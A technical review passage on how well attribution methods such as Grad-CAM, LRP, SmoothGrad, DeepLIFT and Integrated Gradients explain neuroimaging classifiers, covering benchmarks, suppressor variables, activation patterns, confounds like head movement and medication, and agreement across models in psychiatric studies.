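### Why photographs gave a different ranking

Siegel and colleagues ran the same methods on 7,769 photographs from ImageNet and measured how much of each map fell on the labelled object. The ranking reversed, with LRP and Grad-CAM doing well and SmoothGrad doing comparatively poorly.

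Their explanation is that researchers developed and tuned LRP and Grad-CAM on photographs. Objects in photographs have sharp edges, and networks build them up from simpler parts, so the last layer is a sensible place to look for a whole object, such as a dog. A lesion may be only a group of unusually bright voxels, and a deep structure such as the pallidum may fade gradually into its surroundings. A method tuned to outline objects may highlight high-contrast boundaries, such as those around the ventricles, instead of the lesion or structure.

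This is plausible, but the photograph and brain tests differed in more than the type of image. The photograph task was classification, whereas most of the brain tasks were regression. The researchers discarded negative scores for photographs but took absolute values for brains. Most importantly, an object's outline is a weaker standard than a corrected brain measurement. A network may recognise a boat partly by the water around it, and a faithful map would then score lower for highlighting the water. LRP and Grad-CAM may have done well partly because they highlight objects, whether or not the network relies on the whole object.

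The results matter because brain researchers often use Grad-CAM and LRP. Siegel and colleagues cite a 2021 review that found 23 uses of Grad-CAM and its relatives in brain imaging and 5 of LRP. A 2023 review found 9 uses of the Grad-CAM family, 3 of LRP and one of SmoothGrad. Kerstin Ritter, one of the benchmark's senior authors, also co-wrote the Alzheimer's study by Böhle and colleagues, which relied on LRP. *Towards the Interpretability of Deep Learning Models for Multi-Modal Neuroimaging* (Hofmann, Beyer and colleagues, 2022), co-written by some of LRP's developers, applied the method to age predictions for 2,637 people. The benchmark doesn't show that such findings are wrong, but anyone relying on them should repeat the analysis with another method.

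### Simulated brains with altered excitation and inhibition

Structural benchmarks provide little evidence about how well attribution methods work on functional scans, which many psychiatric classifiers use. *Explainable AI techniques for dynamic functional brain imaging* (2025) tested these methods on simulated functional scans. According to one theory of autism, the balance between excitation and inhibition among neurons is disturbed. The researchers altered this balance in chosen regions and trained networks to tell altered brains from normal ones.

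They generated some scans with recurrent neural networks, which allowed them to vary one setting at a time. They generated others with The Virtual Brain, a program that simulates whole-brain activity from the brain's wiring, which gave more realistic signals. The wiring maps had 68 regions for humans and 426 for mice.

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT found the altered regions even when the changes were subtle, when only 1% of regions were affected, and when the signal-to-noise ratio was −10 decibels, meaning the noise had ten times the power of the signal. Noise at that level reduces every correlation to one eleventh of its true value if it is independent in each region. The 1% result is most informative for large networks, since 1% of 68 regions is less than one region. The choice of baseline made little difference.

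These results are encouraging for the two methods, and the simulations resemble psychiatric data more closely than hippocampal volumes do. But the simulated patients all have the alteration the researchers chose. Real patients with the same diagnosis may differ from each other, and they may also move more in the scanner than controls do.

The researchers then applied the approach to 834 resting scans from the ABIDE autism collection. The posterior cingulate cortex and the precuneus, both in the default mode network, separated autistic children from controls most clearly. The researchers present the agreement between this result and the simulations as support for the theory of disturbed excitation and inhibition, but that inference is weak. The simulations show that the methods can locate a disturbed balance when one distinguishes the groups, but a difference with another cause could produce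 high scores in the same regions.

Even a validated method may not give consistent results across studies. Vidya and colleagues also applied Integrated Gradients to ABIDE scans, and it most consistently highlighted the primary and secondary visual cortex. Their classifier used correlations and may have been affected by leakage, so the two studies probably explained quite different models.

### Decoding what people are doing

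For an earlier benchmark, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023) trained convolutional networks on real functional scans to recognise what people were doing or experiencing in the scanner (*Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*). Each input was a map of brain activity during a single trial. One dataset covered five movements (44 people), another looking at bodies, faces, places or tools (44 people), and a third painful heat and thoughts of a former partner (58 people).

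| Dataset | Mean accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Movements | 96.2% | 20% |
| Pictures | 77.8% | 25% |
| Heat or rejection | 89.3% | 50% |

The researchers compared each attribution map with two reference maps. One came from a general linear model, the standard analysis, which tests each voxel separately for a link with the activity. The other came from a program that predicts brain maps from 13,459 published studies. They also tested faithfulness by setting the highest-scoring voxels to zero and recording how many they had to zero before accuracy fell to chance.

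Different methods did better on each of the two tests. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM (a combination of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM) matched the reference maps better. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP, gradient times input and DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over many baselines, did better on faithfulness.

Thomas and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. When people look at faces, activity changes in large clusters of neighbouring voxels, but a network needs only some of those voxels. A faithful map shows only the voxels the network uses, so it looks incomplete beside a standard brain map. The researchers therefore recommend DeepLIFT SHAP or similar methods for understanding the network, and gradient methods for understanding the brain.

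The faithfulness test also gave some methods an advantage. In a linear model, setting a voxel to zero lowers the output by exactly that voxel's gradient times input, whereas the gradient alone does not reflect how strong the signal is. Thomas and colleagues also took absolute values for plain gradients and SmoothGrad, so the removed voxels included some that counted against the right answer. SmoothGrad's failure on this test may therefore be due as much to the test's design as to the method.

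### Where the benchmarks agree

| Method | Siegel and colleagues: finds known region | Thomas and colleagues: removal test | Thomas and colleagues: matches brain maps | Excitation–inhibition simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | Good | Good | Poor | Good |
| Integrated Gradients | Not tested | Good | Poor | Good |
| Gradient times input | Good | Good | Poor | – |
| SmoothGrad | Good | Poor | Good | – |
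| LRP | Poor | Good | Poor | – |

The disagreement over LRP may be smaller than it looks, because the two teams used different rules under the same name. Thomas and colleagues used the γ-rule in the convolutional layers, which strengthens positive contributions but keeps negative ones. Siegel and colleagues used rules that discard negative contributions or give them less weight. Running both sets of rules on both tasks would show whether this explains the disagreement. Readers need to know which rules a paper used, not only that it "used LRP".

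DeepLIFT has performed the most consistently. It also did best in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG* (2023), which used simulated EEG recordings. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients currently have the best support for classifiers trained on functional data. SmoothGrad has the strongest evidence for convolutional networks trained on structural scans.

### How far the results apply to psychiatric classifiers

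A method that fails on these tasks deserves little trust on harder ones. If Grad-CAM can't highlight the putamen when explaining a network trained to predict the putamen's brightness, we have no good reason to believe its map for a schizophrenia classifier. Success is much weaker evidence that a method will work on psychiatric classification, which is harder in ways that the benchmarks mostly leave out.

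Weak prediction alone may not be a serious obstacle to attribution. In Siegel and colleagues' tests, the thickness of the short insular gyrus was the hardest measurement to predict, with an $R^2$ of 0.27, yet SmoothGrad still found the gyrus in 99% of scans. For comparison, Li and colleagues classified autism with 63% accuracy from resting scans and more than 70% from scans during two to three minutes of film. These accuracies correspond to $R^2$ values of about 0.10 and at least about 0.22, if the classifier's outputs are normally distributed with equal variance in two groups of equal size.

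The number of training scans matters more. Siegel and colleagues trained most of their networks on about 36,600 people, so even a weak signal stood out from chance patterns. Matsubara and colleagues had 48 patients with schizophrenia and 117 controls. With groups of that size, the largest chance difference among 116 independent regions would be about 0.48 standard deviations, even if none of the regions truly differed. That exceeds the effect sizes of 0.17 to 0.40 that Yamashita and colleagues found for connections in autism, schizophrenia and depression. With 36,600 people in two equal groups, the largest chance difference would be about 0.03. A classifier trained on a small sample uses chance patterns, so even a perfectly faithful attribution method will highlight regions that have nothing to do with the disorder.

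Siegel and colleagues' correction also removes redundancy from the task, which is one of the hardest parts of the problem. Only one region in the benchmark carries the answer, whereas several regions in a psychiatric scan, such as the left and right thalamus, may carry nearly the same information.

These measures work best for concentrated signals. Before scoring a map, Siegel and colleagues discarded all but the top 1% of its values, which would hide a network's reliance on many weak clues spread over the brain. A map with randomly scattered scores has a relevance mass accuracy equal to the target's share of the brain, so it would score 50% if a disorder involved half the brain. Testing attribution methods on diffuse signals would require a measure of how well the scores rank all the regions, not just whether the top three include the right one.

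Researchers could build a closer test from the same data by drawing 200 people from UK Biobank, giving half of them an artificial disease that involves many overlapping regions, and swapping a random quarter of the diagnoses. The swapping would reduce an accuracy of 80% to 65%, a typical figure for psychiatric classifiers. Repeating this with many samples would show how often each method still finds the right regions. Some of this work may already be under way. The University of Tübingen's *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging*, which runs from January 2026 to December 2028, will use the same kind of localised target to compare methods across network designs and clinically relevant patterns.

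### Reconstruction-error scores

Neither Siegel and colleagues nor Thomas and colleagues tested scores based on reconstruction error, such as Matsubara's contribution weight. Those scores require a class-conditional model, so researchers would have to train one on the same scans to add the scores to a benchmark of ordinary classifiers.

Simulated functional scans would suit this purpose. Suppose every region follows a shared signal $z$ with a variance of 1, which the encoder can estimate accurately because many regions contribute to it. Only the thalamus differs between the groups. Its signal is $0.8z$ plus noise with a variance of 0.36 in controls, and $0.2z$ plus noise with a variance of 0.96 in patients. Its total variance is 1 in both groups, so normalising the scans would not remove the difference.

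If the decoder has learned these relationships, the thalamus has an average contribution weight of 0.84 per frame in patients and 0.37 in controls, while every other region has a weight of zero, so the method would pass this test. It could fail if the encoder had to estimate $z$ from only a few noisy regions, because the altered thalamus would then distort the estimate and therefore the reconstruction of the other regions. A simulation could vary the number of regions, the noise and the size of the latent variable to find when this happens.

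## Regions the model uses and regions the disorder affects

Removal tests and benchmarks can show that an attribution method finds the regions a classifier relies on. Psychiatric researchers usually want to know something else, namely where in the brain the disorder acts. The common argument from one to the other has three premises:

1. The classifier separates new patients from new controls better than chance.
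2. The region scores are faithful to the classifier.
3. Some region, say the thalamus, has a high score.

Researchers who find that a classifier relies on the thalamus's signal cannot conclude from this alone that the disorder affects the thalamus. The classifier may use that signal to cancel noise in another region, or the signal may differ in patients for a reason other than the illness.

### A region that only cancels noise

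Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the problem with two signals:

$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d$$

Let $s$ be 1 in patients and 0 in controls, and let $d$ be noise that affects both regions, such as noise from the heartbeat. The disorder changes region 1 but not region 2. Suppose the two groups are the same size and $d$ is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

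A classifier that uses only region 1 can classify at most 69% of people correctly, and one that uses only region 2 does no better than chance. The linear classifier $f(x)=x_1-x_2=s$ uses both signals and classifies everyone correctly. Its gradients are +1 and −1, so the two regions look equally important.

Region 2 is a suppressor region, and its score correctly indicates that the model uses it. Replacing its signal with the average value of 0 lowers accuracy from 100% to 69%. The score is wrong only if readers take it to mean that the disorder affects region 2.

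Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the best weights for a more general case. If the noise in the two regions has standard deviations $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ and a correlation of $c$, then

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-c\,\frac{\tau_1}{\tau_2}$$

A region whose signal barely fluctuates therefore needs a large weight to cancel large noise in another region. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, this ratio is 2, so the uninformative signal gets twice the weight of the informative one. At least when there are only two regions, scaling both signals to the same variance prevents a suppressor from outweighing the region it corrects, but the weights can still be nearly equal.

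Other attribution methods have the same problem. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists Integrated Gradients, LRP, LIME, counterfactuals and the usual forms of SHAP among the methods that give suppressors nonzero scores. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested many popular methods on artificial data and found the same weakness. Removal tests cannot detect the mistake, because removing a suppressor makes the model worse.

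Averaging signed scores offers some protection against mistaking a suppressor for an affected region. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives a patient scores of $x_1$ and $-x_2$ in this example, so a patient with $d=2$ gets 3 and −2. The averages over all patients are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for the suppressor, $x_2$. If researchers take absolute values before averaging, the averages are 1.17 and 0.80.

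*Explainable AI needs formalization* proposes that a method should give a feature a nonzero score only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. This rule is closer to what a claim about the disorder requires, but it would not suit a developer, who needs to know that the model fails without region 2.

### The same problem in reconstruction error

The contribution weight of Matsubara and colleagues can also credit an unaffected region. Applying it to the two signals above illustrates this. The latent variable $z$ stands for the shared noise, and the decoder predicts a mean of $y+z$ for region 1 and $z$ for region 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. For simplicity, every value of $z$ is equally likely in advance (a flat prior).

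For a patient, the label "patient" allows a perfect reconstruction with $z=d$. Under the label "control", the decoder can produce the extra 1 in region 1 only by raising $z$, which spoils region 2. The best compromise is $z=d+0.5$. Region 1's prediction is then too low by 0.5 and region 2's is too high by 0.5, so the error of each region rises by

$$\frac{0.5^2}{2\times0.5^2}=0.5$$

The encoder's uncertainty about $z$ adds the same amount under both labels, so it cancels. Each region therefore gets a contribution weight of $\mathcal W=0.5$, and the same calculation gives 0.5 for controls. The two weights correctly add up to the log-odds of 1, but half goes to a region the disorder does not affect.

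The equal split depends on the decoder's settings. With the standard normal prior that Matsubara's model uses, the average weights are 0.62 for region 1 and 0.40 for region 2. If the prior is flat but the decoder has a standard deviation of 1 for region 2, most of the misfit moves to region 2. The weights become 0.08 and 0.32, so the unaffected region scores four times as high as the affected one.

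One remedy is to keep $z$ at its value under the right label and switch the label only in the decoder. In the original version of the example, region 1 then gets a weight of 2 and region 2 gets 0. These weights no longer add up to the log-odds, and the method works only if training has kept $z$ unrelated to the diagnosis. Without such a check, the thalamus's high score in the schizophrenia model could partly reflect misfit in other regions, carried over through the latent variable.

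### From weights to activation patterns

For linear classifiers, Haufe and colleagues provide a correction. They distinguish a backward model, which calculates the diagnosis from the signals, from a forward model, which describes how the signals arise from the diagnosis or some other hidden factor. A classifier's weights belong to a backward model. The corresponding forward model has an activation pattern $a$, which for a single output is

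$$a=\frac{\Sigma_x w}{\operatorname{Var}(f)},\qquad a_j=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_j,f)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the signals. In the two-region example, $s$ has a variance of 0.25 and $d$ a variance of 1, so

$$\Sigma_x w=\begin{pmatrix}1.25&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.25\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

Dividing by the output's variance of 0.25 gives a pattern of 1 for region 1 and 0 for region 2, which matches where the disorder acts.

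The researchers also tested the transformation on 100 simulated datasets, each with 64 channels and 1,000 measurements. A distractor was six times as strong as the signal of interest and overlapped with it in one corner of the grid.

| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Classifier weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Classifier weights, penalty on absolute values | 0.65 |
| Classifier weights, penalty on squares | 0.76 |
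| Activation patterns | 0.96–0.99 |

All three sets of weights had large values in a corner that only the distractor reached. Those values recurred across the datasets and would have passed a significance test, so replication and a low p-value don't rule out a suppressor. A penalty that sets most weights to zero may also leave a suppressor among the few regions that remain.

An activation pattern shows how much each region's signal changes, on average, when the classifier's output rises by one unit, but not which regions the classifier uses. For example, if a third region also carries $s$ but the classifier does not use it, that region's weight is zero and its activation pattern is 1. Weights are therefore more useful for debugging the classifier, and activation patterns for studying the disorder.

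For some classifiers, the pattern adds nothing to a comparison of the groups one region at a time. Haufe and colleagues prove that with ordinary least squares or linear discriminant analysis, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each region's signal and the diagnosis, so both methods give the same map. With a penalty or a different loss function, the two maps can differ. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* distinguishes the two maps for a model that predicts age from resting connectivity, because the transformation uses the predicted age instead of the true one.

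If a classifier overfits so much that its output equals the diagnosis for every training subject, a pattern calculated on those subjects is again just the difference between the groups. Calculating the pattern on held-out scans avoids this problem. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* instead retrained its connectivity classifiers on the whole dataset before calculating the patterns, so its maps may reveal little about how the classifiers label new scans.

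Small samples also make patterns noisy. With 165 people, the correlation between an irrelevant connection and the output has a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the largest of 6,670 independent chance correlations would be about 0.3.

### Weak and nonlinear classifiers

The transformation removes a suppressor completely only if the classifier has cancelled all the noise that the suppressor measures. Suppose a penalty on large weights produces the classifier $f=x_1-0.5x_2$ instead. Its output is $s+0.5d$, and it classifies 84% of people correctly. The activation pattern is now 1.5 for region 1 and 1.0 for region 2. Region 2 scores highly because it measures the noise that remains in the output.

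Haufe and colleagues warn that leftover noise has this effect, and suggest using a classifier's accuracy to judge whether its pattern is worth interpreting. This matters in psychiatry, where accuracy is usually much lower than in this example. Researchers can guard against the problem by also reporting each region's covariance with the true diagnosis, which in this example is zero for region 2 however poor the classifier is.

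Nonlinear classifiers cause a different failure. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use three signals:

$$x_1=s_1+d,\qquad x_2=s_2-d,\qquad x_3=d$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ vary independently around zero, and the label depends on whether they have the same sign. The best classifier takes the sign of $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)=s_1s_2$. The gradient of this product with respect to the suppressor $x_3$ is usually not zero, but the linear transformation would give all three signals a score of zero because none of them is correlated with the output on its own.

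This example also shows a problem with requiring a feature to be associated with the target. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ is associated with the label by itself, but the label depends on the signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ that they carry. Normalised resting scans are similar, because patients and controls may differ only in how regions fluctuate together. Applying the rule to single regions' signals could therefore exclude every region, so it makes more sense to apply it to correlations between regions.

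Gjølbye and colleagues' method, PatternLocal, extends activation patterns to nonlinear models. It fits a linear approximation to the classifier around one scan, then measures how each input varies with the approximation's output among similar training scans. In tests on artificial images with known answers, it usually beat ten other methods, though simple edge detectors matched or outperformed it on one task with rotated shapes and correlated noise.

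Two features of the work limit its use in psychiatry. The researchers tuned every method's settings against known answers, which do not exist for psychiatric disorders. Their proof that PatternLocal ignores $x_3$ assumes that signals vary together among similar scans exactly as they do in the whole population. In a small neighbourhood they do not, and the method's scores approach the original weights. For example, if $s$ in the two-region example followed a bell curve with the same variance, and the neighbourhood were a bell curve as wide as the shared noise, region 2 would still get a score half as large as region 1's, with the opposite sign. A wider neighbourhood reduces this error but makes the explanation less specific to the person.

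### How often suppressors reach the top

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that Haufe and colleagues had chosen examples with weak signals. The pair took resting recordings from electrodes in one epilepsy patient's brain and added an artificial signal to between 2 and 38 of the 38 usable channels. They then trained two kinds of linear classifier to detect the signal, varying its strength from 1 to 8 times the background noise.

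Channels without the artificial signal received misleadingly high ranks only when the signal was weak, and they seldom reached the top ten. Testing each channel separately, by contrast, produced false positives when the signal was strong. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can sometimes be trusted but admit that it is hard to tell whether a given dataset is such a case.

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda's result counts against the claim that weight maps are worthless. It is less reassuring for psychiatry, where signals are usually weak. They also found that at the lowest signal strengths, classifiers could perform poorly but still significantly better than chance, which fairly describes most psychiatric classifiers. The noise came from a single person's electrodes, so the study doesn't show how often suppressors rank at the top of weight maps in functional MRI.

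### Confounds

Unlike a suppressor, which is unrelated to the diagnosis, a confound such as head movement differs between patients and controls, so activation patterns do not remove it. The table shows what a good linear classifier would produce for four kinds of region.

| What the region's signal reflects | Does the disorder affect it? | Weight | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disorder | Yes | High | High |
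| The disorder, but the model gets the same information elsewhere | Yes | Near zero | High |
| Noise shared with an affected region | No | High | Near zero |
| Head movement, which is greater in patients | No | High | High |

Neither column of scores distinguishes the region that reflects the disorder from the one that reflects movement.

Modest confounds are enough to explain typical accuracies. If patients and controls differ in head movement by 0.70 standard deviations, and movement follows a bell curve in each group, a model that uses only movement will classify 63.6% of people correctly. Hasan and colleagues' depression classifier had the same accuracy on unseen sites. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether their model relies on movement.

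Hasan and colleagues' model received age, sex and education as inputs, so its ranking of brain regions does not show how much they contributed. Withholding them doesn't isolate their influence, because a network can infer some of them from the scan, as the 2021 model from Matsubara's group did with age and gender. The influence of age is then included in the score of some brain region.

In Pinaya and colleagues' data, sites differed from each other more than patients differed from controls, so a classifier trained on patients from one hospital and controls from another could perform well by identifying which scanner was used.

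Matsubara and colleagues' limit on head movement hardly changed their data, since only four controls and two patients with schizophrenia among the people they kept lost any frames. If patients still moved more than controls, the model could represent the average difference through the diagnosis label, because it assumes that the latent variable has the same distribution in both groups. The researchers do not report whether the groups differed in remaining movement, age or medication.

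Medication may be the hardest confound to remove, because many patients take psychiatric drugs and controls usually do not. If every patient takes a drug and no control does, no statistical adjustment can separate the drug's effects from those of the illness, so researchers need unmedicated patients to tell them apart. Comparing patients on different doses helps less, since doctors may give higher doses to people who are more severely ill.

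### Whether region scores expose a shortcut

A model that relies on a confound because it is easier to detect than the intended signal has learned a shortcut. Developers hope that attribution scores will reveal shortcuts. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether they do on 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs, where they could control the confound. They made three versions of the dataset, with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none, and trained networks on each version. The table shows how well each network separated cats from dogs (AUC).

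| Watermarks in training | Tested with 80% of dogs, 20% of cats marked | Tested with half of each marked | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Half of each | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| None | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The networks in the first row had learned the shortcut, since they did much worse once the watermark stopped predicting the animal. Yet five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP, all highlighted the watermark in all three kinds of network. The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the watermarked area's relative score, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%.

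Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly follow visually striking features rather than what the network has learned. But in their results, networks trained without watermarks were less accurate when one appeared, so the watermark did affect their output and a high score there was not simply false. Even so, a developer could not have used these maps to tell which networks had learned the shortcut.

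The finding matters most for structural scans, which contain sharp boundaries such as the edges of the ventricles. Normalised region signals have no bright edges, so networks that take them as input may be less prone to this error. The researchers also used absolute values, which do not show whether the watermark pushed the output towards "dog" or "cat".

Suppressors make it even harder to find shortcuts. Suppose region 2 in the earlier example measures head movement, patients and controls move equally, and the classifier uses region 2 to subtract the effect of movement from region 1. A developer who sees region 2's high score may wrongly conclude that the classifier is using movement as a shortcut, and delete the region. The classifier's output then depends on how much people move, and its accuracy falls to 69%.

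Tests that vary the confound are more informative than region scores. Researchers can train a classifier on movement, age and site alone to see how accurately these predict diagnosis, or test the original classifier on patients and controls matched for movement. They can also check whether the original classifier's output rises with movement among controls. Because no controls have the disorder, a strong relationship would show that the output depends on movement or on something that accompanies it.

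### Confounds in plausible regions

High scores in the motor cortex could simply reflect fidgeting in the scanner, since fidgeting uses the motor cortex and restlessness is common in several psychiatric disorders. Most readers would be suspicious of high scores outside the brain, but they could easily take high scores in the motor cortex for a sign of disturbed motor circuits.

Drugs are even more likely to act in regions that the disorder could plausibly affect. Influential theories of schizophrenia emphasise dopamine circuits partly because antipsychotics block dopamine receptors. A classifier that detects the drugs' effects may therefore highlight the regions those theories predict.

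When researchers check attribution scores against what they already believe about a disorder, they remove confounds that look strange but keep those that resemble the disorder's expected effects. Published maps may therefore seem more trustworthy than unpublished ones even if they are no more accurate.

### Agreement with earlier studies

Matsubara and colleagues make a typical argument from plausibility when they discuss their top regions. They conclude that the model "identified the brain regions related to each disorder" because earlier studies mention the same regions.

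The findings that Matsubara et al. cite involve the same regions as the model's results, but the match is weaker than it first appears. They cite nine studies linking these regions to the two disorders, and six of those measured the size or grey matter of brain structures. The model received normalised resting signals, which do not measure size. Finding that the thalamus is small does not confirm that its connectivity is unusual. The thalamus also counts as a match for both disorders, and one of the studies cited to link the cerebellum to bipolar disorder covered schizophrenia as well.

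How much a match proves depends on how many regions the literature already covers. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{match})}=\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{real})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{false})}$$

Suppose a high-scoring region has a 50% chance of being affected by the disorder, and earlier studies have reported every affected region. If an unaffected high-scoring region has a 10% chance of also appearing in those studies, a match with the literature raises the probability that the region is affected to 91%. If that chance is 80%, a match raises the probability only to 56%.

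Matches are even easier to find with lists of ten regions. The next table is based on a hypothetical method that picks ten of the 116 AAL regions at random.

| Regions already linked to the disorder | Expected matches in the top ten | Chance of at least three matches | Chance that all ten match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 (30%) | 3 | 63% | Below 0.01% |
| 58 (50%) | 5 | 95% | 0.06% |
| 93 (80%) | 8 | Over 99.9% | 10% |

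These shares are hypothetical, but if half the atlas already appears in the literature, a paper that discusses three familiar regions out of ten has shown very little. Vague region names increase the number of matches. "Temporal gyrus", for example, could refer to any of six AAL regions, three in each hemisphere.

Even a surprisingly good match may reflect a shared mistake. If earlier studies also compared medicated patients with unmedicated controls, they may have found the same drug effects. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes a similar risk with suppressors. If a method highlights the same suppressor in study after study, experts may come to believe that the region carries information about the illness, and later researchers may then take agreement with those experts as confirmation. Experts may also reject a correct result because it involves a pattern nobody has noticed before.

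To test agreement fairly, researchers would need to fix the list of previously reported regions before seeing the model's attribution scores, using only studies of the same kind of measurement. They could then compare the number of matches with the number expected from random lists. They should also check whether a schizophrenia model's regions match the schizophrenia literature better than the literature on depression or bipolar disorder. If the regions match all three equally well, the agreement may reflect which regions researchers study most.

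### Association and cause

Even without suppressors or confounds, a difference between patients and controls does not show that a region causes the disorder. The difference may have existed before the illness as a risk factor, or it may result from years of poor sleep, isolation or stress. It may also reflect the brain compensating for a problem elsewhere. A classifier can use a difference of any of these kinds, and its region scores do not distinguish between them.

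This matters when researchers propose high-scoring regions or connections as targets for treatment. In the two-region example, a treatment that raised region 2's signal by 1 would lower a patient's output from 1 to 0, and the classifier would label the patient a control although the illness had not changed. Lowering region 1's signal would have the same effect on the output, but would help the patient only if that signal contributed to the illness instead of resulting from it.

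Some researchers now distinguish the regions a model uses from the regions a disorder affects when they state their conclusions. Shen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAlign*, present attribution maps for a classifier of mild cognitive impairment, a condition that can precede dementia. They interpret the maps as "model-derived attributions rather than validated clinical or causal biomarkers".

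Stronger claims need other kinds of evidence. Scans taken before people become ill can show whether a difference comes first, though not whether it causes the illness. A trial that stimulates the region in some patients and gives others a sham treatment can test whether changing the region's activity improves symptoms.

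## Agreement across models, datasets and studies

Few research groups can scan people years before they fall ill or run a stimulation trial. They more often rely on agreement between analyses. If several analyses give the thalamus a high score, the result is less likely to be an accident, but how much less likely depends on what differed between them. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025), a study of tabular data rather than brain scans, treats consistency under small random changes to the data or the algorithm as a precondition for reliability. Brain-imaging analyses can also differ in larger ways.

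| What changes | What disagreement may mean | What agreement may still come from |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Several solutions fit the data equally well | Chance patterns in the same training data |
| Architecture | Different networks use different regions | A confound in the shared dataset |
| Attribution method | The methods measure different things, or one is unfaithful | Two methods that amount to the same calculation |
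| Atlas or preprocessing | The result depends on how researchers prepared the scans | Regions so broad that almost any result fits |
| Sample | The scores reflect chance, or the patients differ | A confound common to both samples, such as medication |
| Study | Any of the above | Overlapping data, or authors who discuss only familiar regions |

Equally accurate networks may rely on different regions that carry the same information, so their scores can disagree without any of them being wrong. If half of 50 training runs rely on the left thalamus and half on the right, each side ranks high in only 25 runs, but at least one side ranks high in all 50. Researchers can detect this by grouping regions with similar signals before measuring agreement.

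### How much overlap to expect

Most papers publish a list of top regions, and overlap between short lists is a strict measure of agreement. Suppose two analyses each score the 116 AAL regions, and the paired scores follow a bivariate normal distribution.

| Correlation between the two sets of scores | Average number of regions shared by the two top tens |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.30 | 2.0 |
| 0.53 | 3.2 |
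| 0.75 | 5.0 |

Even scores that correlate at 0.75 produce lists that differ in half their entries. Two lists of ten regions would share one region by chance. Two random lists of ten connections out of 6,670 would share only 0.015 connections on average.

### Seven networks trained on the same scans

In *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps*, Jelitzki, Reichenbach and Windberger trained seven convolutional networks on structural scans of the same 192 people. They trained two from scratch, and the other five had been pretrained on other data, ranging from video clips of human movement to scans for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. The networks' accuracies did not differ significantly (p = 0.89), and their AUCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.85. With only five folds per network, this comparison could have missed a modest difference.

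The researchers expected networks that had learned real signs of schizophrenia to converge on similar regions. To check this, they made Grad-CAM maps of correctly classified test scans and eliminated networks whose maps looked implausible. Sequence 1, OhNet, Med3D and RiekeNet failed because more than about half of their maps' total score lay outside the brain. The other three networks passed a test of whether the map's centre fell in a similar place from person to person. Mixed Convolution was then eliminated because its maps' centres did not differ clearly between patients and controls (p = 0.06), leaving BrainID and ResNet18.

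The high scores outside the brain are odd because the researchers had already removed the skull and other surrounding tissue. Jelitzki and colleagues suggest that implausible maps may be a sign of memorisation. The networks might also have used the outline of the brain, or Grad-CAM might have put the scores in the wrong place.

In the last elimination step, the researchers kept only networks whose maps were centred differently in patients and controls. They then tested whether the remaining networks' maps differed between the two groups, so the selection partly determined the result. For each network, the maps differed in one large connected area. The reported size of ResNet18's area exceeds the 262,144 voxels in the map that the paper describes, so either one of the figures is wrong or they refer to different resolutions.

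The researchers then took the 1% of voxels in each area that differed most between the groups, and the two networks had none of these voxels in common. This may be only weak evidence of disagreement, because Grad-CAM maps are so coarse. If a network halves each dimension of a 64 × 64 × 64 image four times, its last layer has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 positions, each covering 1.6% of the image. The top 1% of voxels could then all come from a single position, and two broadly similar maps could easily peak in neighbouring positions.

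The networks agreed better at the level of AAL regions. Both sets of top voxels lay mainly in frontal regions, and they shared two regions on the right side: the triangular part of the inferior frontal gyrus, and the superior frontal gyrus. BrainID's map also emphasised temporal regions, while ResNet18's emphasised the right insula and putamen. The two frontal regions also appeared in an analysis of the overlap between the two large areas, but that analysis reused the same maps and so adds no independent support. The superior frontal gyrus is also one of the larger AAL regions, so a coarse frontal map could easily include it.

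The experiment can't show whether the networks or the attribution method caused the divergence. Grad-CAM often missed the correct region when Siegel and colleagues tested it on tasks with known answers, so it could have produced different maps for two networks that used the same regions. Jelitzki and colleagues also used only the best fold for each architecture. Two copies of ResNet18 trained on different folds might have differed as much as ResNet18 differed from BrainID.

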